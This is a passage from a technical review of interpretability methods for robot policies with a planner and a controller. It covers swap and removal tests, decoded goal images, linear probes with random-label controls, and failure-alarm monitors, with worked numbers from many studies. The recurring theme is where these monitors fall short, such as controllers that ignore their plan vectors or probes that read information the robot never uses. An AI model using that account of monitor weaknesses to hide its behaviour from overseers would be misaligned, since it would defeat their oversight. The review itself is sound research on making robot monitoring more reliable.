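CALVIN's controller needed the vector because one desk allows many tasks, but in much robot training data each scene has only one task. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA using only camera images, with the instruction hidden. It succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same type of model trained with instructions. If both figures come from 50 trials per task, the gap could be due to chance.

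They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of tasks:

| LIBERO group | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the first three groups, each scene has a single task. In the Goal group, the scene has the same bowls, stove and drawer whether the task is to put a bowl in the drawer or on the stove, and the model without instructions nearly always failed.

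Lian and colleagues explain this with a bound from information theory:

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Here ℓ is the instruction, a the action and v the camera view. H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction after seeing the scene, and H(ℓ | a, v) is the uncertainty after also seeing the action. The difference, I(ℓ; a | v), measures how much the action reveals about the instruction beyond what the scene already does. If every scene with a cabinet comes with "open the cabinet", H(ℓ | v) is 0, so I(ℓ; a | v) must be 0 too. A model that ignores the instruction can then fit the training data as well as one that uses it.

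The bound also holds if we replace the instruction with a subgoal vector. If a planner computes the vector deterministically from an instruction and an image, and the controller receives the same image, the vector can't be harder to predict from the image than the instruction was, so adding a planner doesn't by itself solve the problem.

But the bound measures only information, not the computation needed to extract it. When Helix picked up the toy cactus, its large planner made a connection that its small controller might never have learned. A controller can therefore rely on a vector even if a more capable network could have predicted that vector from the scene.

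The experiments by Lian and colleagues show that a model can succeed without the instruction, but they don't prove that a model trained with instructions ignores them. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) comes closer to proving this by removing the language from tests of VLAs that had been trained with instructions. All of the models kept high success rates on LIBERO. When given new instructions in familiar scenes, they often reached for the object from the training task.

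Lian and colleagues' remedy, LangForce, changes the training. Their controller receives 64 learned vectors from a vision-language model. During training, the system computes these vectors once with access to the instruction and once from the images alone. An extra term in the loss rewards vectors that help the model predict the instruction better than the scene alone would. Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. Success on a real arm that had to pick out the right vegetable rose from 59% to 81%. They also recommend collecting more data in ambiguous scenes, which they consider the more fundamental solution.

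### Sampling and steering a plan vector

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied a vector interface in *Reasoning as a Distribution*, using scenes where more than one action satisfies the instruction. Suppose a robot faces two identical cubes and is told to pick up a cube. If a planner always outputs one vector and is trained to minimise squared error, it learns the average of the demonstrations. When half of them went left and half went right, that average is a point between the cubes, where there is nothing to grasp.

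Their Generative Plan Latent instead learns a probability distribution over plans and draws one from it. A plan z might be three numbers that give the position of the chosen cube. The system works as follows:

1. A frozen vision-language model turns the image and the instruction into a vector c.
2. The planner starts from a random point z₀ and moves it in a few small steps. At each step, a small network takes in the current point, the time t and c, and outputs a velocity.
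3. Another small network, the projector, converts the finished plan into eight tokens of 2,048 numbers each.
4. The system places these tokens beside the image and instruction tokens, and the controller produces movements from all of them.

Cercola and colleagues mix a random point z₀ with a plan z from a demonstration to get zₜ = (1 − t)z₀ + tz, and train the velocity network to output z − z₀, the direction from the random point to the plan. Suppose the left cube is at −1, the right cube is at +1 and the random point is 0.2. If the network outputs the velocity toward the right cube, that velocity is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A step of length 0.25 then moves the point to 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.4.

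A classifier lets a person choose the cube. It takes in a half-finished plan and estimates the probability that it will turn into the requested one. The system then adds the classifier's gradient to the velocity:

v(guided) = v + w ∇ log q(y | zₜ, t, c)

Here q is the classifier's probability for the request y, and w sets the strength of the guidance. For the request "left", with a gradient of −1 and w = 2, the velocity becomes 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. The point moves to −0.1 instead of 0.4, and further steps can take it to the left cube. Neither the planner nor the controller needs retraining.

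Cercola and colleagues connected this planner to π₀, an earlier relative of π0.7. They froze π₀'s original weights and trained the projector together with a small LoRA adapter in the controller. As they increased the guidance, the share of runs in which the robot followed the request rose from 0.48 to 0.94.

Applying the same kind of guidance to the movements of a version without plans brought no reliable improvement. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the classifier identified the intended cube from the movement data with only 49 to 57% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. Cercola and colleagues therefore present it as a comparison of two complete systems.

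Another experiment compared plan vectors with language, using one controller that could take either. The language planner was an existing robot model that writes out its reasoning and names a cube. The steering range, which is the difference in behaviour between opposite requests, averaged +0.54 for the plan vectors and +0.02 for the language planner. The robot grasped a cube in 50% of attempts with the language planner and 33% with plan vectors. Counting successful grasps would therefore have favoured the language planner, even though which cube was requested had almost no effect on what the robot did.

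This doesn't mean that vectors are generally better commands than words. When Cercola and colleagues put the instruction directly into the controller's text input, the steering range was between +0.13 and +0.20, although the robot then grasped a cube in only 13% of attempts. People had much more success steering RT-H with words.

In these tests a person could have read the plan, since its numbers gave a position. A controller can also follow a vector whose coordinates have no labels. Cercola and colleagues trained a network to compress the arm's future path, 16 positions in space, into two unlabelled numbers, and used those as the plan. Guidance then led the robot to the requested cube in 78% of runs, compared with 50% for the original π₀. This result was statistically indistinguishable from that of the readable plan.

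### Measuring redundancy

Cercola and colleagues expect a plan vector to matter only when it contains information about the decision that the controller can't already get from the observation. They estimate the redundancy with a probe, a small model that they train to predict the decision y from c:

R = 1 − H(y | c) / ln m

H(y | c) is the probe's average error on scenes not used to train it, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct decision. m is the number of possible decisions, and the formula assumes they are equally common overall. R is 0 if the probe can only guess, since H(y | c) then equals ln m, and 1 if it always predicts the correct decision with certainty.

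With two cubes, ln m = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. A probe that gives each cube a probability of one half has an average error of −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.693, so

R = 1 − 0.693/0.693 = 0

Now suppose the probe gives one cube a probability of 0.9 in every scene and is right nine times out of ten. Its average error is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.325, so

R = 1 − 0.325/0.693 ≈ 0.53

To test whether redundancy affects behaviour, Cercola and colleagues moved to LIBERO and a newer model, π0.5. They used instructions that didn't name the target, so only the plan could specify which of two bowls to take. One set of demonstrations followed π0.5's usual behaviour, which made the choice of bowl fairly predictable from the scene. The other set paired the same scene with both choices. They trained six copies of the controller's adapter on each set, then supplied plans for one bowl or the other.

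| Demonstrations | R | Took bowl 1 when the plan specified it | Took bowl 2 when the plan specified it | Steering range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual choices | 0.47 | 89.7% | 29.4% | +0.19 |
| Both choices in each scene | 0.00 | 97.4% | 67.2% | +0.65 |

The percentages count only runs in which the robot grasped something. With the habitual data, the robot took bowl 1 in 89.7% of these runs when the plan specified bowl 1, and in 70.6% when the plan specified bowl 2. The steering range is the difference, 0.897 − 0.706 ≈ 0.19. Anyone who tested only plans for bowl 1 would have thought that the controller followed its commands.

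Only the demonstrations differed between the two sets, so this is good evidence that redundant training data makes a controller less responsive to its commands. In a separate experiment on six tasks, replacing a quarter of the habitual scenes raised the steering range from +0.24 to +0.44, and replacing all of them raised it to +0.64.

The absolute values of R are less dependable. For the habitual scenes in this second experiment, three ways of estimating R gave 0.06, 0.14 and 0.23, though all three ranked the data mixtures in the same order. A simple probe may also miss clues in the image that the controller can use, which would make R too low. Declaring a robot safe to interpret because its R was below a fixed threshold would therefore be risky.

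Redundancy can also change during a task. In another simulation, Cercola and colleagues made the target invisible to the camera partway through. Keeping the plan from before the target disappeared raised success by up to 36 percentage points over the original π₀ and worked much better than computing a new plan from the incomplete image. The advantage went away when the target disappeared late or not at all. A kitchen controller might likewise make little use of its command while the cup is in view and depend on it once a cereal box blocks the camera.

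Cercola and colleagues list several limitations. They ran every experiment in simulation and had to construct most of the ambiguous scenes themselves, because existing benchmarks contain few. They switched to π0.5 because π0 succeeded in only 3 of 300 attempts when the instructions didn't name the target. They registered four predictions about effect sizes before the LIBERO experiment, and none came true. Adding the plan interface lowered the grasp rate by 27 percentage points, even after the new demonstrations had removed the redundancy. They don't know whether the principle holds for other kinds of robot task or for other models that reason before acting.

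### Swapping or removing the vector

These experiments suggest a practical test for any robot with a vector interface. Swap the vector for another one, or remove it, while holding the observation fixed, and measure how much the behaviour changes. For the kitchen robot, it could go like this:

1. Choose a scene in which at least two commands make sense, such as a table with a cup and a plate in reach. Save the camera images, the joint readings and the random seed.
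2. Run the planner on this scene twice, once with an instruction to fetch the cup and once with an instruction to fetch the plate, and keep both vectors.
3. Run the controller on the saved observation with each vector in turn. If the controller also receives the instruction directly, keep that the same.
4. Compare the two movements with each other, and with the change that a new random seed produces by itself.
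5. Repeat the swap over whole tasks, in both directions, and count how often the robot fetches the object that the vector specifies.

This test measures how much a vector influences the controller and in which direction, whereas the bias-free projection in FeUdal Networks guarantees only that the goal has some influence.

*Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) reports a removal test on a vision-language-action model that plans where a robot arm should end up before moving it. With the other inputs and the random noise held fixed, erasing the planned endpoint changed the movements 0.6% as much as drawing new noise did. Swapping the main camera image changed them 281% as much, and swapping the instruction 158% as much. The robot completed just as many tasks with every planned endpoint erased. A supervisor who could read the plans perfectly would therefore have learned almost nothing from them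 about where the arm was going.

The researchers then changed how the plan enters the controller. Erasing the endpoint now changed the movements 42.6% as much as noise did and lowered the success rate by 7.4 percentage points. With the plan intact, the success rate on a set of long tasks rose from 91.0% to 96.2%.

A swap can also reveal whether the movement changes in the right direction. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) uses a form of swapping called activation patching on three VLAs, again with the noise fixed, and measures the effect as

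E = ⟨τ(swap) − τ(original), τ(target) − τ(original)⟩ / ‖τ(target) − τ(original)‖²

Each τ is a path of the arm, the angle brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and τ(target) is the path the robot takes when the instruction names the other object. Suppose we look only at where the paths end, and the plate is 20 cm to the right of the cup. If the swap moves the end of the path 14 cm to the right, E = (14 × 20)/20² = 0.7. E is 0 if the swap causes no movement towards the plate, and 1 if it has the same effect as changing the instruction.

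Swapping what the controller receives through three neighbouring layers gave E values of up to about 0.7 in two of the models and over 0.4 in the third. But when the swap changed both the object and the layout so that the target stayed in the same place, E never exceeded about 0.02. These controllers were responding to location rather than object identity. Testing only commands that led to the same place would therefore have wrongly suggested that the controller ignored the planner.

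*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) also found that swapping the internal state that π0.5's controller receives redirects the arm. When the new state was computed from another instruction and the observation stayed fixed, the arm moved in a direction closer to that of the new instruction's task (cosine similarity 0.44) than to those of other tasks (0.18).

In the three VLAs of the patching study, the controller receives information about the scene only through the language model. Helix's controller also receives camera images directly, so it could respond much less to a swap. Figure would have to run the patching test on Helix to find out.

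Removing a vector is simpler than swapping it, but the result can be misleading. When Cercola and colleagues withheld the plan from a controller trained to use one, it grasped a cube in none of 48 attempts. The original π₀ succeeded in 5 of 48, and a version trained without plans in 6. The controller may have failed because a missing plan was an unusual input, although it had trained without the plan 40% of the time. Swapping in a vector from another instruction in the same scene at least gives the controller the kind of input it normally receives.

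The test also has to measure the controller's own movements. *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026) reports that a decoder's error in predicting how the scene will change rose by 181% when the robot's latent action vectors were set to zero. This shows that the decoder needs the vectors, but the controller could still be ignoring them.

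## Reading a subgoal by picturing it or replaying it

If swapping a subgoal vector changes what the robot does, it is worth finding out what goal the vector encodes. Researchers can do this without describing the goal in words, by searching for a situation that matches it, giving the controller the same goal for a long time and watching what the robot does, or turning the goal into an image.

### Finding the state that matches a goal

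A goal in FeUdal Networks is a direction in which the latent state should move. To interpret a goal gₜ issued in state sₜ, Vezhnevets and colleagues searched the states that came later in the game for the one with the highest value of

cos(sₜ′ − sₜ, gₜ)

where t′ is the later time step.

They did this for every step in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge and counted how often each frame was the best match. The few frames that matched many goals showed useful waypoints. Two were near the ladder and the key, roughly where earlier researchers had placed subgoals by hand.

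The search always returns a frame, even if nothing in the game came close to the planner's subgoal. It also ignores distance, so a tiny movement in the right direction matches as well as a long one. Because it needs the later frames, a supervisor can't use it for advance warning.

The results also don't show that the goals caused the behaviour. Training shifts the planner's goals towards movements that led to reward, so if the agent regularly climbs the ladder and takes the key, the goals will come to point that way even if the controller makes little use of them.

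*LaWAM* (2026) uses a related method that works before the robot moves. Its subgoal is a predicted grid of features, one for each patch of the camera image. A researcher selects a patch that shows the robot's arm and measures its similarity to every patch in the prediction. The resulting heat map shows where the model expects the arm to be, and the researcher can later compare it with the arm's real position. The map locates only what the selected patch shows, so a map of the arm doesn't show where the model expects the cup to be.

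### Holding one goal fixed

Replaying a goal gives better evidence of its effect. In the submarine game Seaquest, Vezhnevets and colleagues recorded the planner's goals during play, then fed one of them to the controller for an entire episode. They averaged the submarine's position over all frames to make a heat map. Different goals kept the submarine in different parts of the screen, and one made it surface for air. They also held goals fixed for 200 steps in a 3D water maze, and each goal produced a different path from the starting point.

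The controller also learned from the game's score, so it might sometimes surface regardless of its goal. The comparison with other goals makes this less likely to explain the whole pattern. But the test is artificial because it gives the controller one goal for a whole episode, whereas the planner normally issues a new goal at every step and the controller acts on the sum of about ten. The controller may therefore do things in the test that it would never do in ordinary play.

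*Act with Intent* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2026) used a similar method on a VLA. The network that produces movements also computes eight "intent" vectors halfway through, without a separate planner. Training pushes these vectors to match the internal vectors of a vision-language model that is given the next 1.6 seconds of a demonstration.

Lee and colleagues identified the part of these vectors that indicates progress through a task. While a simulated robot was trying to put a spoon on a towel, they overwrote that part and the matching information in the predictions that depend on it. With values from late in a task, the arm skipped the grasp, moved to the towel and pressed down with an empty gripper. With values from early in a task, it pushed the spoon around without closing the gripper. An observer could tell from these mistakes that the altered values represented progress through the task.

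Overwriting by itself also lowers the success rate. When the new values came from the same task and the correct stage, the robot succeeded in 32 to 70% of attempts on three tasks, compared with 74 to 90% without overwriting. A replay should therefore include a control that overwrites with values from the same task and stage. For a kitchen robot, the replay should also take place in simulation, since the unknown vector might make the robot pick up a knife.

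### How Director turns a goal into a picture

Director, the agent whose planner chooses one of eight options for each of eight slots, can produce a picture of every goal while it acts. Hafner and colleagues built it from these parts:

1. A world model compresses the camera images and past actions into a latent state of 1,024 numbers. Its image decoder learns to reconstruct the camera image from that state.
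2. A goal autoencoder learns to compress a latent state into the eight choices and to expand them back into 1,024 numbers close to the original state.
3. Every 8 steps, the planner makes a new set of choices, and the autoencoder expands them into a goal vector g.
4. The controller receives the current latent state s and the goal g, and chooses an action at every step.
5. For human viewers, the world model's image decoder turns g into a picture. The controller doesn't use this picture.

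The planner learns from the task's reward plus a small bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. When Hafner and colleagues let it choose all 1,024 numbers in the subgoal vector directly, it did surprisingly well in some environments but failed where rewards were rarer.

Each choice among eight options carries 3 bits of information, so a complete goal of eight choices carries 24 bits, the same as one pixel of an ordinary colour image. Director's camera images in the ant maze have 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels, so most of the detail in a decoded goal has to come from what the decoders learned about typical scenes.

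The controller's reward for reaching the goal is

r = (g · s) / m²

where s is the state after the action and m is the length of g or s, whichever is longer. For the goal (3, 4), the state (3, 4) earns 25/25 = 1. The state (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction but is much shorter, so it earns only 5/25 = 0.2. FeUdal Networks' cosine ignores length, whereas this reward makes the goal a particular state, which is something a decoder can draw.

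In the standard version of Director, the controller receives no task reward, so a supervisor has some reason to expect it to pursue the goal shown in the picture. Adding task reward raised Director's performance to match that of DreamerV2, the leading non-hierarchical agent on which Director builds. Designers therefore have a reason to add task reward, but the controller could then earn more by departing from the pictured goal.

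### What the pictures showed

In the ant maze, a simulated four-legged robot has to find an object using its own camera, and the walls have different colours to help it work out where it is. The decoded goals showed a purple wall in the middle of the maze, then the object, then the brown wall behind the object. By heading for the brown wall, the robot stepped onto the object and collected its reward. The planner used fewer intermediate goals later in training, as the controller learned to cover longer distances.

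Crafter is a survival game with an inventory at the bottom of the screen. Director's planner directed the agent to collect wood, stone and tools by producing goals that showed more of them in the inventory. Other goals showed a cave where the agent could find stone. As night fell, the goals showed a small cave or island where the agent could hide from monsters.

For Walker, a simulated two-legged figure, the goals showed it leaning forward with both feet off the ground above a shifting floor pattern. The controller determined the leg movements.

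Some of the other pictures would be less helpful to a supervisor. In Pong, the planner's subgoal showed a higher score on the scoreboard, which reveals nothing about how the agent will play. For a simulated humanoid, the subgoal showed an extended pose with open arms, and the controller produced energetic forward jumps that would be hard to predict from the pose alone.

### What a picture leaves out

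A single image can't show velocity, but a latent state can contain it, so Hafner and colleagues think the planner's subgoals for Walker probably also specified high forward speed. For a kitchen robot, a picture of a glass just above the table could mean that the arm should lower the glass gently or bring it down hard.

The picture also doesn't show how soon the controller should reach the goal. Director's planner issues a new goal every 8 steps, but it can choose states much more than 8 steps away, and often learns to choose the most distant ones the controller can reach. The ant robot acts 50 times a second, so 8 steps take 0.16 seconds. If the picture shows a distant wall, the planner may replace the goal many times before the robot gets there.

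The picture also doesn't show which parts of the scene matter. In one 3D game, the controller reached the balloons shown in its goals even when the wall texture differed from the picture. Hafner and colleagues suggest adding masks so that the planner can specify only the relevant parts of a state. They also suspect that their reward lets the planner mark some numbers in the subgoal vector as unimportant by setting them to zero. The image decoder would still have to fill in every pixel.

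A decoder can also produce a convincing image from a vector unlike any it was trained on. Director's image decoder learned from states the agent had experienced, but some of the 16.8 million possible goals may not resemble those states. A supervisor might be suspicious of a blurred image but would have less reason to doubt a sharp image of the wrong scene. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) describes a related problem in models that predict the results of a robot's actions. According to an earlier benchmark, MiraBench, these predictions can be too optimistic, or can look plausible while ignoring disturbances that would make the robot fail.

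A predicted picture may be accurate even if the subgoal vector contributed little to it. Lee and colleagues had their model predict the visual features of the scene at the end of a short segment of behaviour, then searched for the real scene that matched best. The correct scene ranked first for 72.6% of about 10,000 segments. It still ranked first for 59.1% when they set the intent vectors to zero, so much of the prediction came from the current observation and instruction.

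Swapping the vectors gave clearer evidence that they affect the output. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues inserted the intent from another task, and the search returned that task's final scene in 78.6% of cases and the original task's in 0.1%. *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* gives one example of a similar effect, in which tokens from another recording made the decoder predict changes that didn't fit the scene. Anyone who relies on decoded pictures should run such a swap, as well as the separate test of whether the controller follows the vector.

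### Pictures of robot plans

In newer systems, the picture is often optional. *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) decodes its subgoals into coordinates in one simulated maze and into images in another. The images come from a separate decoder trained to match the future frames that the subgoals represent.

Zhang and Wu (2026), in *AcrossWAM1.0*, describe a robot model that predicts a visual subgoal as a grid of features rather than as an image. They added an image decoder only so that people could inspect the predictions. Over a simulated run of 33 prediction steps, the decoded images kept the layout and the relevant motion at first, then became increasingly blurred.

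The robot doesn't need the image decoder to run, so a company could leave it out of the product to save memory. An investigator would then need to obtain it separately. But the features come from DINOv3, an existing image network that stays frozen during training, so a decoder trained for these features could still work after the company retrains the planner, unless the company also replaces DINOv3.

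π0.7 avoids the need for a separate decoder because its controller can receive the generated picture itself. But Ai and colleagues randomly left out parts of the command during training so that the controller could also work without them. Showing it a picture therefore doesn't guarantee that it will rely on the picture.

The pictured goal may also be impossible to reach. *PILOT* (2026) uses a video model to generate a video of a task from start to finish and takes evenly spaced frames as subgoals. It notes that these frames can be "unreachable or poorly timed" and uses a second model to assess whether particular movements are feasible.

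In *Is the Future Compatible?*, Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) compared predicted futures with what happened when robots carried out their planned actions in simulation. They measured the difference between the predicted and actual scenes in latent space, before any decoding into images. The robots generally succeeded more often when the predictions were more accurate. A classifier that used only this measure had an AUC of 0.77 for one robot model and 0.88 for another. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5.

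These figures cover only tasks on which successful attempts had better predictions on average, so they overstate how reliable the measure is across all tasks. On some other tasks, such as turning on a tap, failed attempts had better predictions because the robot had stalled and the model correctly predicted that almost nothing would change. A supervisor who checked only whether the predicted pictures matched what happened would have missed these failures.

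### Whether pictures help people

Hafner and colleagues suggest that decoded goals could help people investigate failures afterwards, and could sometimes allow a person or a program to intervene while the agent is running. Their evidence is a set of example episodes with the decoded goals shown beneath the camera images. They didn't test whether viewers could diagnose a failure or stop one in time. Live monitoring would be demanding for a person, since at 50 actions per second Director produces more than six new goals every second. An automated monitor could keep up, but it would need a reliable way to recognise when a decoded goal is dangerous.

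*DHP* (2025) calls its hierarchical agent "highly interpretable and predictable" and supports this with sample plans. Such examples can show that a plan makes sense to someone who already knows the task, but to test whether people can predict the agent's behaviour, researchers have to ask them to predict it.

The closest evidence comes from *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well people could diagnose an agent's failures. Seventy people watched videos of an agent failing to make coffee in a modified version of Crafter. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had moved, removed or blocked an object. Participants had to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions, so random guessing would be right one time in sixteen.

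Everyone saw the video and four still images from it. One group also saw a generated image beside each still, showing what the world should have looked like for the agent to choose the correct action. That group identified the change in 64.9% of cases, compared with 26.5% for the others, and took about the same time. The generated images helped least when the missing object wasn't essential to the recipe. In those cases, accuracy was 27.0% with the images and 3.0% without them.

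These images showed the conditions under which the agent would have acted correctly, whereas a decoded subgoal shows the state the planner has set as its next target. Singh and colleagues also trained each agent on one fixed layout so that small changes would confuse it, so the differences between the expected and real scenes may have been unusually easy to spot.

To test whether the decoded goal helps people predict what the robot will do, researchers could pause a video before the arm has clearly moved towards the cup or the knife, show half the viewers the decoded goal, and ask everyone which object the robot will pick up. Some of the pictures should be wrong. In the coffee study, people who saw the generated images also trusted the agent more, but no group saw deliberately misleading ones, so it's unclear whether people would still trust the agent after seeing a wrong picture.

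## Probing the vectors for named properties

A supervisor often wants to know one particular thing, such as whether the robot is about to pick up the cup or the knife. A probe can predict this directly from the vector, whereas someone viewing a decoded picture has to work out what matters in it. The probe requires someone to choose the question beforehand and collect labelled examples.

### A linear probe for "the target is the cup"

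To build the probe, researchers record many subgoal vectors and label each one "cup" or "not cup". The simplest kind multiplies every number in the vector z by a learned weight, adds the results and turns the total into a probability:

s = w · z + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Suppose z = (1.2, −0.5, 0.8), w = (2, 1, −0.5) and b = −0.5. Then s = 2.4 − 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1, and p is about 0.73, so the probe gives a 73% chance that the target is the cup. Training the probe adjusts w and b but leaves the robot's own weights fixed.

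A good score on vectors held back from training shows that the information is present and that a weighted sum can extract it. A poor score could mean either that the information is missing or that a weighted sum can't extract it. For example, if the planner encoded "cup" by giving the first two numbers the same sign, the vector would identify the cup perfectly, but no weighted sum could detect it.

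The score also depends on where the labels came from. A probe predicts behaviour if its labels record which object the robot went on to pick up. With labels taken from the instruction, it shows only that the vector encodes the named object, and the robot may often pick up a different one. *Encoded but Not in Control* reports that probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a robot model from NVIDIA, recovered the object named in the instruction almost perfectly. Yet when that object was not the scene's usual one, π0.5 went for the usual object in 86.5% of simulated trials and GR00T N1.7 in 96.5%.

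Those probes read the activations for the instruction's words inside the language model, not a single vector passed to a controller. The instructions also differed only in the object's name, so the probes may have done little more than recognise that word.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) found the same gap in five VLAs. A probe on late-layer activations could identify which kind of prompt the robot had received, such as a correct or an empty one, with over 99% accuracy. But when π0.5 was told not to do a task, it still did it in 29 of 30 attempts.

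### Checking that the probe isn't doing the work

A probe with enough adjustable weights can memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this, using probes that identify parts of speech from a language model's activations. In their control task, every distinct word receives one of 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it appears. The random tags don't depend on grammar, so the probe has to memorise them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

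| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags. But the large network learned random tags nearly as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about the language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, still presents this comparison with random tags as the baseline for probes.

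For the kitchen robot, an equivalent control would assign "cup" or "plate" to each scene at random and give every vector from that scene the same label. If the probe learned these random labels easily, it could have achieved its score on the real labels by recognising scenes.

A probe might also succeed just by detecting how far along the task is, since robots often pick up the cup first. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models by shuffling the real labels among activations from the same position in a sequence. All 50 of its main probes did better with the real labels than with shuffled ones. The same test on a robot would shuffle labels among vectors from the same stage of the task.

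Selectivity isn't a perfect measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe built from a whole language model, which scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By this measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The control assumes that activations contain no information about the random tags. But if the activations identify the word, a capable probe can learn which random tag goes with it, so the control score partly reflects the activations too.

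A second probe that receives only the controller's camera image would help show how much the subgoal vector duplicates that image. *ReSteer* (2026) trained a linear classifier to identify a robot's task from visual activations computed without the instruction. Its accuracy was low and erratic before the grasp, when scenes for different tasks looked alike. Later, the image could be enough to identify the task. A probe's average accuracy over a whole task can therefore be high even if its accuracy is poor in the seconds before the arm commits to the cup or the knife, when a warning would be most useful.

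### Reading progress from π0.5

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, built a failure alarm from a linear probe on π0.5. They averaged the activations in a layer of its vision-language model, so they examined the model's internal activity rather than a command between two levels. They did not test the controller.

They labelled each moment t of a successful demonstration of length T with the share of time remaining, 1 − t/T, and trained the probe to predict it. While the robot works, the monitor computes

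lag = (predicted share remaining) − (1 − t/μ)

where μ is the average length of a successful demonstration. If successes take 200 steps on average, half the task should remain at step 100. If the probe estimates that 0.8 remains, the lag is 0.3. The alarm goes off when the lag passes a threshold.

On 600 simulated attempts, half of them failures, the monitor separated failures from successes with an AUC of 0.909, where guessing would give 0.5. At a threshold that gave false alarms on 5% of successes, it caught 64% of failures by the end of the attempt but only 19% by the halfway point. The lag grows with time even if the probe's estimate never changes, so a plain timer would also catch many attempts that overrun. Comparing the monitor with a timer would show how much the probe adds.

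The probe needs no examples of failure, and each reading takes about 0.026 milliseconds, compared with 550 milliseconds for a monitor based on a separate vision-language model. It also worked on unfamiliar tasks, with an AUC of 0.900 when Bhardwaj and colleagues trained it on three of six tasks and tested it on the other three, for every possible split.

On a real robot arm, the results varied more. Judged moment by moment, the AUC was 0.87 for stacking blocks and 0.26, worse than chance, for pouring coffee beans. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans are too small in the image to change the activations much. But when they left bean pouring out of the training data, the AUC on that task was 0.84. Each task had only 20 test attempts, so neither figure is very reliable. Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average of 0.78 across tasks, but the six figures in their table average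 0.72.

They also trained the probe on PaliGemma, the vision-language model from which π0.5 was built. The probe's predictions explained 69% of the variation in progress on successful attempts, compared with 83% for π0.5. Most of what the probe reads is therefore available to a network that never learned to control a robot. This doesn't matter much for a failure alarm, which can work even if π0.5 doesn't use the information about progress, but it would matter for an alarm about the robot's planned actions.

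### Grouping the activations of GR00T N1.5

Clustering groups nearby vectors without using labels, and people then work out what each group has in common. Wulff, Lanza and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, applied it to 24,000 moments from 24 tabletop tasks performed by a simulated humanoid. They examined both the activations that GR00T N1.5's vision-language model passes to its controller and the activations inside the controller. The first set is the interface itself, though they averaged its many token vectors into one.

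At first, the method produced an average of about 15,700 clusters, so most moments had their own cluster. Compressing each vector to 100 numbers and giving more weight to the tokens the controller attended to reduced the average to about seven. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when clusters are compact and far apart, rose only from 0.08 to 0.16, so even the best clusters were poorly separated.

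Clusters inside the controller separated early moments from late ones, and different uses of the arms, more clearly than clusters at the interface did. To name the clusters, Wulff and colleagues had another vision-language model describe the five moments nearest each cluster's centre and summarise what they shared. Most of the names were variations on picking up an object and putting it in a container, so a supervisor could hardly use them to tell commands apart. Wulff and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the names is a limitation.

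### What else a latent action contains

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Unlock Task-Centric Latent Actions*, probed latent actions, which are learned vectors that serve as a kind of command. One network infers a latent action from two successive video frames, and a second network uses it to predict the later frame from the earlier one. An agent then learns to output latent actions, and a small decoder turns them into movements. This lets robots learn from videos that contain no record of the motor commands.

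Anything that changes between frames can end up in the vector, including irrelevant motion. Nikulin and colleagues put moving videos behind a simulated robot arm and trained linear probes to predict the arm's real actions from the latent ones. The probes' errors rose sharply, and the agents' success rates fell almost to zero. When they trained the second network to predict the next frame with the background video removed, the probes were about as accurate as they had been without the videos, and the agents' success rates recovered.

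Clean copies of real videos don't exist, so activations from a vision-language model replaced the target frame. The best prompt was an instruction to ignore the background and focus on the arm and the object. This raised success up to sixfold.

They caution that a probe can show that a vector encodes the real action but not that the vector is free of noise, so they also measured whether the agents succeeded. The same caution applies to using probes for oversight. A probe might detect "pick up the cup" in a subgoal vector with perfect accuracy while the vector also specifies a dangerous speed or changes when someone walks past.

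### Changing the activations to test their effect

To find out whether the robot uses what a probe reads, researchers have to change it. One way is to remove the probe's direction from the vector:

z′ = z − [(w · z) / (w · w)] w

In the earlier example, w · z = 1.5 and w · w = 5.25, so z′ is about (0.63, −0.79, 0.94). Now w · z′ = 0, so the probe outputs 0.38 whatever the original vector was. If the robot still reaches for the cup, it wasn't relying on the direction of w, but it could be using other information in the vector that identifies the cup and that the probe missed.

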